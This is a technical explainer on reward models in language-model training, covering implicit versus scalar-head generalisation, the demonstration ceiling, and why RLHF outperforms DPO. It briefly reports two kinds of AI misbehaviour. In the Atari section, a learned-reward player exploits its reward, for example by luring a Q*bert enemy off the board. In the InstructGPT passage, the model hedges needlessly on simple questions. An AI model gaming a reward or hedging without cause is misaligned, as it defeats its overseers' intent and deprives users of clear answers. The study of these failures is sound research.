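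Razin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified case, nothing the implicit model learns carries over to new tokens. They assume that the backbone is fixed, every training response is a single token, and each kind of reward model can rank all the training comparisons correctly. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate then brings both kinds to perfect accuracy on the training data. But on test comparisons between tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training, however good the backbone's representations are.

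The proof relies on the output layer's structure. Training changes a token's row in the output matrix only if the token appears as a response in the data. For an unseen pair such as "sure" and "never", neither row changes. Both tokens' probabilities may fall as "yes" becomes more likely, but they fall by the same factor, so their scores remain equal. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half right, which gives an accuracy of 50%.

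The scalar head can do better because it has a single vector for all responses. As training continues, its direction approaches that of the max-margin separator u*, the shortest vector that satisfies

u* · (h_w − h_l) ≥ 1 for every training comparison

After enough training, the scalar head correctly ranks every test pair that u* does. In the two-dimensional example, which has a single comparison, u* is about (0.69, −0.54). It points in the same direction as the head after one step and also ranks the paraphrases correctly. The theorem doesn't establish how many pairs u* ranks correctly in general. That depends on the representations, and with bad ones the scalar head could do worse than guessing.

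Each assumption limits how far the result applies to real reward models. Responses of more than one token usually share many words with the training data, so an implicit model will normally carry over some of what it learned. When the backbone can change, a step on one token can also change the scores of tokens that never appeared in training, so those scores need not stay tied. The result for the scalar head assumes that some vector satisfies every comparison and that training runs until the loss approaches zero, but developers usually stop after one epoch, on labels that people often dispute. The theorem identifies a weakness in implicit models, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is in practice.

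### Reworded answers to simple questions

The first experiment stays close to the theory. Each prompt is a question about whether the language model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four preferred responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models and updating every parameter. They then tested the reward models on paraphrases of these responses, such as "My response would be certainly" (preferred) and "I lean toward nope" (rejected).

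| Responses | Prompts | Scalar head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

Razin and colleagues could predict the scalar head's success from the starting networks' hidden representations, before training any reward model. They computed u* from these representations and checked it on the paraphrases. It ranked all of them correctly for the chat models and about 97% for the pretrained ones. The theory assumes a fixed backbone, but its prediction also held when the backbone could change during training.

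The implicit models did far worse than guessing, which the theorem alone would not predict. Competition between synonyms is one reason, but the wording of the test probably also contributed. Both paraphrases of the agreeing answers begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training responses and none of the preferred ones. An implicit model that had learned to make "My" less likely as a first word would therefore give the agreeing paraphrases lower scores. This is still reliance on surface wording, and the scalar head did not make the same error. But the 2% comes from unfavourable wording in this test and should not be taken as typical of paraphrases.

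### Rewording and new subjects in real data

The larger experiments used six chat models with one to eight billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained one set of reward models on 2,000 general comparisons from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 comparisons of correct and incorrect solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics benchmark. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible, and translate them into French and Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the original meaning.

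The table shows average pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Test comparisons | Scalar head, chat training | Implicit, chat training | Scalar head, maths training | Implicit, maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
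| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the scalar head was more accurate than the implicit model on all three reworded versions of UltraFeedback, and on the paraphrases it was more accurate in all 18 runs. However, it was already ahead by about the same margin on the original test responses. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by between six and seven points, while translation lowered the scalar head's by about ten points and the implicit model's by only about three. The scalar head's lead on reworded responses is therefore not evidence that rewording lowers its accuracy less.

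Razin and colleagues explain the gap on the original test responses by noting that these, too, are worded differently from the training responses, though both come from the same collection. That is reasonable, but Lin and colleagues found no such gap on held-out data. The amount of training may account for the disagreement. Razin and colleagues made five passes through a small dataset, until the models ranked more than 99% of it correctly, which gives an implicit model plenty of opportunity to memorise particular words.

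When the subject changed, the scalar head had no clear advantage. After chat training, it averaged 62.1% on the mathematics and code tests, compared with 72.0% for the implicit model. After mathematics training, both scored close to chance on the chat and code tests, at 50.5% and 51.7%. The only exception was code, where the implicit model was again well ahead. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

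RewardBench's mathematics comparisons are weak evidence for either side. The scalar head scored higher on them than on held-out comparisons from its own training benchmark, which suggests that it was helped by a cue that is easier to detect than correct mathematics. A likely cue is the boxed answers that distinguish the correct solutions. An accidentally learned preference for boxed answers could explain both the scalar head's 98.8% after mathematics training and the implicit model's 73.7% after chat training.

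Lin and colleagues did find that the scalar head was ahead after a change of subject, when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The two results are compatible, because a news summary is much more like a Reddit summary than a computer program is like a chat response. How different the new subject is probably matters more than whether it counts as new.

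Tests gave less support to other explanations for the difference between the two kinds of model. The same pattern appeared when a scalar head used the average representation of all the tokens instead of the last token's alone, which made its score depend on every position, as an implicit score does. It also appeared when the implicit model had no π_ref. An experiment on finding routes through graphs counts against the idea that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them.

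The theory also held for a third kind of reward model, in which the language model is prompted to say whether a response is correct and the probability of "Yes" is the score. This model keeps the output layer, as an implicit model does, but uses it only once, after the whole response. Its score therefore depends mainly on the representation of the complete text, so it should behave like a scalar head. It did so on the agree/disagree paraphrases, which it ranked perfectly, and on the reworded UltraFeedback responses, where it averaged 66.6% against the scalar head's 66.5%. How a judgement carries over to another response thus depends mainly on whether the score is based on a representation of the whole response or on the probability of its particular words.

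The scalar head is more accurate than the implicit model, and it also spreads scores further apart. On the UltraFeedback test, the typical gap between two responses' scores was about 1.0 standard deviation with the scalar head and 0.8 with the implicit model. Larger gaps mean higher reward variance, which helps a policy learn faster.

### How far the representation can take a judgement

If this mechanism is right, a judgement carries over to the extent that the backbone represents responses of similar quality similarly. A paraphrase keeps the original response's meaning, and language models represent meaning well, so much of the judgement carries over to it. The backbone may represent the tact of a reply and the correctness of a proof along quite different directions, in which case training on comparisons of one does little to help the model score the other. This is consistent with the near-chance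 results on chat after training on mathematics.

Some direct evidence suggests that representations group responses by quality. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared the hidden representations that a policy produces for pairs of responses. On average, the representations were more similar when both responses were preferred or both were rejected than when one was preferred and the other rejected, and the gap widened in the deeper layers. Pairs with more similar representations also received more similar scores from a separate reward model. These are averages, so many individual responses could still have representations close to those of responses of a different quality.

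If transfer depends on the representation, training that changes the representation substantially should reduce transfer. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that, among reward models trained on different languages, those trained on English comparisons kept their representations closest to the original chat model's and transferred best to other languages. The same relationship held across tasks. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the gains on unfamiliar data from keeping the output layer during reward training.

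Whether mentioning the swimming raises the score of the beach post's summary can depend on the backbone. Suppose that in many training comparisons, the preferred summary kept a detail relevant to the poster's question. If the backbone represents relevance separately from the particular detail, mentioning the swimming will raise the score even though no comparison involved the weather. It won't if the backbone represents only the particular details, such as a first date or a bicycle.

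A scalar head can also score an unseen response above every response in its training data. In the two-dimensional example, a response at (1.4, 0) would score 0.63, compared with 0.38 for the preferred response. If quality continues to increase in that direction, the higher score is correct. But the head would give the same score to any text the backbone placed at that point, including a bad response.

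## The limit set by demonstrations, and the argument that a reward model lets training pass it

A scalar head can give a new response a higher score than any response in its training data. How much this could improve the policy depends on how well the policy would do without the scores, when it can only imitate the demonstrations. The limit of imitation can be stated exactly.

### What imitation can be expected to reach

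The SFT loss does not depend on whether a demonstration is good. If 30% of the summaries in the data leave out the poster's question, the network that fits the data best also leaves it out 30% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work this out for a group of k experts, each equally likely to answer any given prompt. Expert i gives response y to prompt x with probability f_i(y | x). With unlimited data, the network with the lowest loss reproduces the average of the experts' distributions:

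f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ f_i(y | x)

The expected quality of a response is a sum of qualities weighted by probabilities, so averaging the distributions also averages the quality:

Q(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ Q(f_i)

The demonstration ceiling is the average quality of the experts' demonstrations. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one expert is as good as the network or better. The ceiling limits the network's expected quality, but a single response can exceed it. The network can write a summary as good as the best demonstration, but only as often as the experts did.

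In practice, a network can fall short of the limit set by its demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. An SFT network learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it generates a response it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike any in the demonstrations.

### When an imitator beats its demonstrators

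The proof assumes that the network's probabilities are used unchanged. In practice, developers often sharpen them by raising each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and near τ = 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token.

Suppose an expert answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert exactly is also right 60% of the time. If its answers are sampled at temperature τ = 0.5, it is right 90% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as τ approaches 0, because no single wrong answer is as common as the correct one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best expert when a single expert errs at random, and when several experts each know one area and guess elsewhere.

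The researchers tested the idea on chess, using small language models trained on the written moves of online games. One model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, another on players below 1300, and a third on players below 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two both played at a rating of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the best players in its training data. The researchers explain that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes scattered blunders, while the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than blunders. The moves in the third dataset also varied less, so there was less noise to remove. They add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

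Low temperature also does harm when demonstrators share a mistake, because it makes the most common answer more common whether or not it is right.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two more exceptions. If experts mostly answer questions in their own fields, an imitator can combine a lawyer's knowledge of law with a doctor's knowledge of medicine and do better overall than either. This case drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every prompt. An imitator can also combine facts that no single expert combined, if the data is varied and includes other examples of such combinations. The experiments were small and controlled, and the framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

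Demonstrations now often come from stronger models, which raises the limit above what human writers could set. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning, starting directly from a pretrained network. When its developers trained a 104-billion-parameter model to imitate the large model's solutions, the smaller model scored 86.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 71.2% when it learned through reinforcement learning of its own. Imitation can therefore be more effective when a stronger model is available to supply demonstrations, but the developers of the strongest model don't have that option.

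### The argument for passing the ceiling

The case for reinforcement learning with a reward model rests on four premises:

1. People can recognise better responses than they can write.
2. A reward model can learn this ranking from their comparisons.
3. The learned ranking still holds for responses better than the demonstrations.
4. Training can bring the policy to produce such responses.

If all four are true, training on the scores can raise the policy's average quality above that of the demonstrations.

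Recognising a good answer can be hard when its quality depends on facts. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, and they warn that judging an answer's accuracy often takes expertise, even with a search engine. They had the model quote its sources as it browsed so that labellers could check the answer against the quotations. This makes judging easier, but a labeller can still approve an answer that repeats a source's mistake.

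The argument also assumes more than it needs to about what labellers can recognise. Because the limit is an average, training can pass it by making the model produce responses like the better demonstrations more often. For that, labellers only have to tell good demonstrations from bad ones. They need to recognise responses better than anyone could write only if the aim is to surpass the best demonstrators.

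The learned ranking reflects whatever labellers reward, even if it doesn't make a response better. InstructGPT sometimes replied to a simple question by saying that there was no one answer, even when there was a fairly clear one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to favour hedging. Random disagreements between labellers do less damage because they largely cancel out.

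Even a ranking that is right for ordinary responses may fail for better ones. Suppose that in every training comparison, the preferred summary is the one with more of the relevant details. A score that keeps rising with each relevant detail fits this data, and so does one that rises up to the level of the best training summary and then falls. How the network scores responses better than those in its training data depends on its representation, so the premise that it ranks them correctly needs to be tested on better responses whose quality is known.

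### Extrapolating from poor play in Atari games

Video games provide such a test because they keep score. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, collected twelve demonstrations of each of eight Atari games. The demonstrations came from a program at successive stages of its training, which was stopped while the program still played poorly. The researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true scores and trained a reward network on pairs of short excerpts with a Bradley–Terry-type loss. They hid the score display, so the network could use only the rest of the picture to predict which excerpt was better. Then they trained a new player with PPO to maximise the learned reward.

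The table shows true game scores. The imitation column is for a program trained to copy the demonstrations, and the last column gives the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
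| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

The new player beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while the imitator scored below even the average demonstration in all of them. But a high score doesn't prove that the learned ranking was right, so Brown and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true score on games played much better than the demonstrations. The two matched well for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. By this test, the premise about ranking held in five of the eight games. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear win or loss. In Q*bert, it tracked the true score poorly, and the player got its enormous score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which happens in none of the demonstrations. In Hero, the learned reward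 produced a player that scored nothing.

The method often worked despite considerable error in the rankings. Online workers who ranked the demonstrations by watching videos matched the true order in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The new player still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With demonstrations from human beginners, it beat the best of them in three of five games.

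These reward networks learned from scratch. A language reward model starts with a much richer representation from pretraining, but text has no built-in score to check its rewards against, and several features that increase with quality, such as length, can keep increasing after quality stops improving.

### How far training moves the probabilities

The remaining premise is about whether the policy can reach better responses. The KL penalty makes part of this question answerable with algebra. For a single prompt, write π₀(y) for the SFT network's probability of response y. The policy's training maximises

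J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The solution is the formula behind implicit reward models:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. To see why, put the score that this formula implies, r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z, into J. The terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / π*(y) ]

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting probability as the prior and the score as evidence.

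Training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, the reward model's scores equal their true quality, and β = 1.

| Quality | Starting probability | Multiplied by e^quality | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.22 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4.02 | 0.31 |
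| 4 | 0.1 | 5.46 | 0.43 |

The average quality starts at 2.0, which is the limit set by the demonstrations if the SFT network imitates them perfectly. Training raises it to 3.08. A weaker penalty with β = 0.5 raises it to 3.69, and the average approaches 4 as β approaches zero. A stronger penalty with β = 2 raises it only to 2.55.

Lowering the temperature would give worse answers here. The most common answer is the worst one, so the average falls to 1 as τ approaches 0. A lower temperature favors the answers demonstrators give most often, whereas the scores add information about which of those answers people prefer.

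In this example, training can pass the ceiling without any new answers, by shifting probability toward the better existing ones. This requires accurate scores, because a reward model that misranks the top answers would shift probability to the wrong ones. The average cannot exceed 4 at any value of β.

### Responses the policy never tries

Now add a fifth answer, of quality 5, with a starting probability of exactly zero. Multiplying zero by e^(5/β) leaves zero, whatever β is.

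A language model's output layer almost always gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can in principle produce any text, unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even tokens drawn at random would eventually spell out a correct solution. But with GPT-2's vocabulary, the chance of drawing one particular 48-token summary that way is roughly one in 10^226.

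If an answer has a starting probability of one in a million, the formula raises it to about twelve in a million at β = 1 and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.05. But the formula only describes the best possible policy, and training has to find that policy from samples. It would take about a million attempts, on average, for this answer to turn up once and receive its high score. So very few answers are strictly impossible to reach, but a real training run is limited by which ones the policy samples within its budget.

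Scores can also help a policy approach a rare response in stages. If summaries that mention the weather score a little higher than those that don't, training makes them more common, and a remark that it will be no day for swimming becomes more likely too. A check that only marks answers right or wrong gives no such help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, the rewards have no variance and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even though it most needs to improve on such problems. A reward model rarely gives all the failures the same score, so the policy can usually still learn something, provided that the differences in score reflect differences in quality.

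### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning ever gives a language model new abilities. Most of the evidence comes from problems with checkable answers. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only shifts probability towards solutions the model could already find, it should raise pass@1 but barely change pass@k for large k.

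Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the models they started from caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters, given 128 attempts at each problem, solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the starting model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

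Later work found the same pattern on a smaller scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, found that training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered best-of-64 coverage by about three. The practitioners observe that reinforcement learning frees a model from the limits of its demonstrator, but that "the base model's own latent ceiling is stubborner".

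Shifting probability can still lead to choices that the starting model would not have made. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a four-billion-parameter model whose first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They then had the starting model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy reached 18.4%, nearly the whole gain. The starting model could therefore carry out the better plans when the trained model selected them, but sharpening the starting model's own distribution gave no consistent improvement on these problems.

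There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, within limits. During the training of *Ring-Zero*, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Its developers interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening, though they still regard what the model learned in pretraining as an upper bound. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Subjects that pretraining covers well, such as standard mathematics, leave little room for such gains, which would explain the results of Yue and colleagues.

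The model also seems to need something to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to chain three to five calculations if its SFT data had included chains of two. Without those examples it gained nothing, although it could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier result in which the separate skills were enough. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model wrote programs that simulate moving objects. After training, the model could combine skills in ways that had almost always failed before, but its success rate stayed near zero on motion that called for a different kind of solution.

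Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to a handful of problems at or just beyond the limit of what their model could solve in 256 attempts. They trained their model on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Since the stronger model wrote the new solutions, this is partly a result about demonstrations.

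*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the outcome, improving much on the starting model requires exponentially many reward queries in the worst case. Typical problems may be far easier.

On balance, in subjects that pretraining covered well, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give good responses it could already produce. It extends abilities modestly where the model already has some skill. The dispute over whether it adds new abilities has limited bearing on the demonstration ceiling, because the ceiling concerns the average attempt and both sides agree that first attempts get better. The dispute does affect how far above the ceiling a policy can go before it runs out of good responses to favour.

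### Language models against their demonstrators

Stiennon and colleagues made the first clear comparison of this kind for text, using summaries written by Reddit users as the demonstrations. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model over the demonstrations 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT network ten times as large. For a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 70%. This was partly because its summaries were longer, and correcting for length lowered the figure to about 65%.

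The researchers generated all these summaries at a temperature of zero. The SFT network therefore had any benefit of low temperature, and it still fell short of the demonstrations. This makes it unlikely that the policy beat them just by being less noisy. However, the demonstrations set a low limit. Reddit users were not writing to the labellers' criteria, and labellers gave the top mark for overall quality to only 23% of their summaries, compared with 45% of the larger policy's.

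WebGPT was compared with stronger demonstrators, who used the same text-based browser as the model and followed instructions much like those given to the labellers. They provided about 6,000 demonstrations, and the reward model was trained on about 16,000 comparisons. The best system used best-of-64 with a 175-billion-parameter SFT network, and labellers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues argue that imitation alone should not be preferred more than 50% of the time, though they allow that it might be if the imitator were less noisy than the people it copied.

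The other WebGPT results suggest that the SFT network did not come close to matching the demonstrators. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to single answers from the SFT network 68% of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the SFT network would win only about 37% of the time against the demonstrators. The policy trained with reinforcement learning beat the SFT network 58% of the time, so the same calculation gives it about 45% against the demonstrators. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that WebGPT passed its demonstrators because it could choose among many attempts at each question while they had only one, and that reinforcement learning alone may have fallen just short.

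The main comparison for InstructGPT was with the 175-billion-parameter SFT network, which was trained to imitate demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses 73.4% of the time. That is a large improvement, but an SFT network's responses can be much worse than its demonstrations, as the summaries and probably WebGPT show. The result therefore doesn't establish that InstructGPT's responses were better than the demonstrations.

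The same experiment does show how much the limit depends on the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. These models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons with the SFT network, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts. The public tasks were mostly easy to grade automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

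*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning for agents that search for information, giving each agent 64 attempts at 300 problems. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 251 of them at least once, the one trained by imitation 247 and the untrained one 243. These differences are small, and they don't measure how well an agent does on an average attempt. In one category of questions, though, imitation lowered the score from 77% to 73%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 81%.

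## Whether the reward model itself is the source of the gain

Policies trained with a reward model beat SFT networks, but they also use more data. An SFT network learns only from demonstrations. The comparisons used to train a reward model also identify worse attempts, since each label prefers one summary to another. The improvement may therefore come from the comparisons, and a reward model may be only one way of using them.

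### Why a reward model should not help

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no calculation on a set of data can yield more information about its source than the data contained. A reward model is computed from labellers' comparisons and a pretrained network, so it cannot contain more information about the labellers' preferences than those two did together. Sampling new responses during reinforcement learning adds no such information either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person.

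Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using an implicit reward and starting from the same pretrained network. This is simpler than training a separate reward model and then optimising the policy against it, but the longer procedure often performs better in practice. That is surprising, because information can be lost when the comparisons pass through a separate reward model, and DPO skips that step. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the longer procedure does better.

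### When both routes reach the same policy

They first proved that under ideal conditions the two procedures produce the same policy. In the simplest version, direct training treats log π(y | x) as a response's score and finds the policy π̂ with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. Two-stage training finds the scoring function r̂ with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, then the policy that maximises the average score plus entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and here it replaces the KL penalty.

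Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy's log probabilities can. Both procedures then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same scores, and r̂ = log π̂. By the reweighting formula, the best policy for r̂ is

π(y | x) = e^(r̂(x, y)) / Z(x) = e^(log π̂(y | x)) = π̂(y | x)

Z(x) is 1 because the probabilities of π̂ add up to 1, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training had already found.

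The proof works for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses. It assumes that each stage has a single optimum and finds it exactly. With a KL penalty, the same argument shows that two-stage training matches DPO, provided that the policy network can represent the best policy for each loss. If two-stage training does better in practice, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

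### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues then compared the procedures on the Reddit summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a policy with DPO and a scalar-head reward model, both from the same SFT network and the same set of about 93,000 comparisons.

For each prompt, they sampled 25 summaries from the SFT network, ranked them with the reward model, and kept the top and bottom ones as a new comparison. They then trained the SFT network with DPO on the new comparisons, using the same settings and number of updates as before. Both runs used DPO and differed only in the comparisons the policy learned from, so any difference in their results can't be due to PPO being a better optimiser.

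With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate was 10 to 12 points higher for the policy trained through the reward model. The gap stayed about the same when both procedures used smaller fractions of the data. The reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, by ranking 25 of that policy's summaries for each prompt, even though the reward model had been trained on no additional human judgements. This second round also improved the policy on a measure that combines fit to the data with the KL penalty, so the gain didn't depend on having GPT-4o as the judge.

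The experiment is a simplified version of RLHF, since the team generated the summaries in one batch instead of sampling throughout training. Choosing the best and worst of 25 summaries may also produce clearer contrasts than the original pairs had. That advantage still depends on the reward model, which ranks the summaries.

### Rival explanations

A policy might learn more from judgements of its own responses than from judgements of other models' responses. Swamy and colleagues reply that the reward model's judgements of the policy's responses add no new information, and that one could in principle compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling at all. Even so, samples from the policy could make learning easier in practice.

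One of their experiments suggests that the source of the responses matters. They made a new dataset of paired summaries from the SFT network and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Training directly on these pairs did about as well as training the SFT network through a reward model, so the gap between the two methods closed. However, GPT-4o also judged the evaluation, which may have helped the policy trained directly on its labels.

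*CroCo* reports stronger evidence that on-policy data matters. It trained a nine-billion-parameter model with DPO on another model's responses and kept the rest of the procedure unchanged. The gains over the starting model were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training on the model's own responses had improved it in 10 of 14 settings.

The dataset of SFT summaries was meant to test another idea, that reward models do better because they can learn from more varied data than policies can. If that were the whole explanation, this narrow dataset should have removed the benefit. But a second round that used the reward model to rank samples from the DPO policy still improved that policy.

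Others have suggested that DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to its starting point on responses outside its data. In earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not completely close the gap, and both procedures in the summarisation experiment used the same form of regularisation.

Extra samples could also make the optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even when the existing ones already determine the solution. To test this, the team added the SFT prompts to the second stage, which nearly tripled its data but barely changed the win rate.

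The last rival explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The team compared a scalar-head model with two implicit ones, one using the policy's plain log probabilities and the other using DPO's change in log probabilities. On held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, the scalar head was the most accurate and DPO's score the least. The same order emerged in best-of-n as n grew, for samples from both the SFT network and the DPO policy. Reward models therefore do generalise better, but their lead on the held-out comparisons means that whatever causes the difference must also affect familiar kinds of response.

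### A simple scorer narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues propose that the advantage comes from a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where a scorer only has to check that a route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to choose the correct turn at every junction.

Writing is similar, because a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give a formula for what it has to learn. The best policy multiplies the SFT network's probability for each token by e^(q/β) and rescales, where

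q(text so far) = β · log[ average of e^(r/β) over the SFT network's completions ]

Suppose half of the completions of a partly written summary would score 2 and half would score 0. With β = 1, q for the partial summary is log[(e² + 1)/2], or about 1.43. A scorer only needs to give the finished summaries 2 and 0, but the policy's probabilities have to reflect 1.43 here and the corresponding value after every other beginning. These values also depend on how the SFT network tends to continue, which has nothing to do with what people prefer.

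According to this explanation, the first stage of training finds a fairly simple scorer that fits the comparisons, and the second stage searches only among policies that are best for some simple scorer. Direct training searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not best for any simple scorer. With limited data, direct training is more likely to produce one of those policies.

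One objection is that the reward model and the policy have the same backbone, so neither has a smaller set of functions to search. Swamy and colleagues answer that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. They prove that if the first stage is restricted to simple reward models, two-stage training gives the same result as direct training restricted to the corresponding policies. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum and that the resulting policy's implicit score is also simple. It does not establish that real reward models are simple.

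The best-of-n results offer some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one of the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better. However, noise in the human labels could have produced a similar plateau by limiting what any reward model could learn.

### Two tests designed to remove the gap

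If the explanation is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging a response is no simpler than writing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks.

The first test used two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. A policy that writes so little has almost nothing to plan ahead for, so learning to write a summary should be about as easy as learning to score one. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. The reward model then ranked samples from the DPO policy as before, but another round of training raised the win rate by only about 1%.

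The other task was designed to make scoring harder. Its gold reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the response in the same order. To compute this score, a network would need to know the reference summary for every post, and a network that knew it could write it out. Training through the reward model gave no improvement over DPO. A second pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

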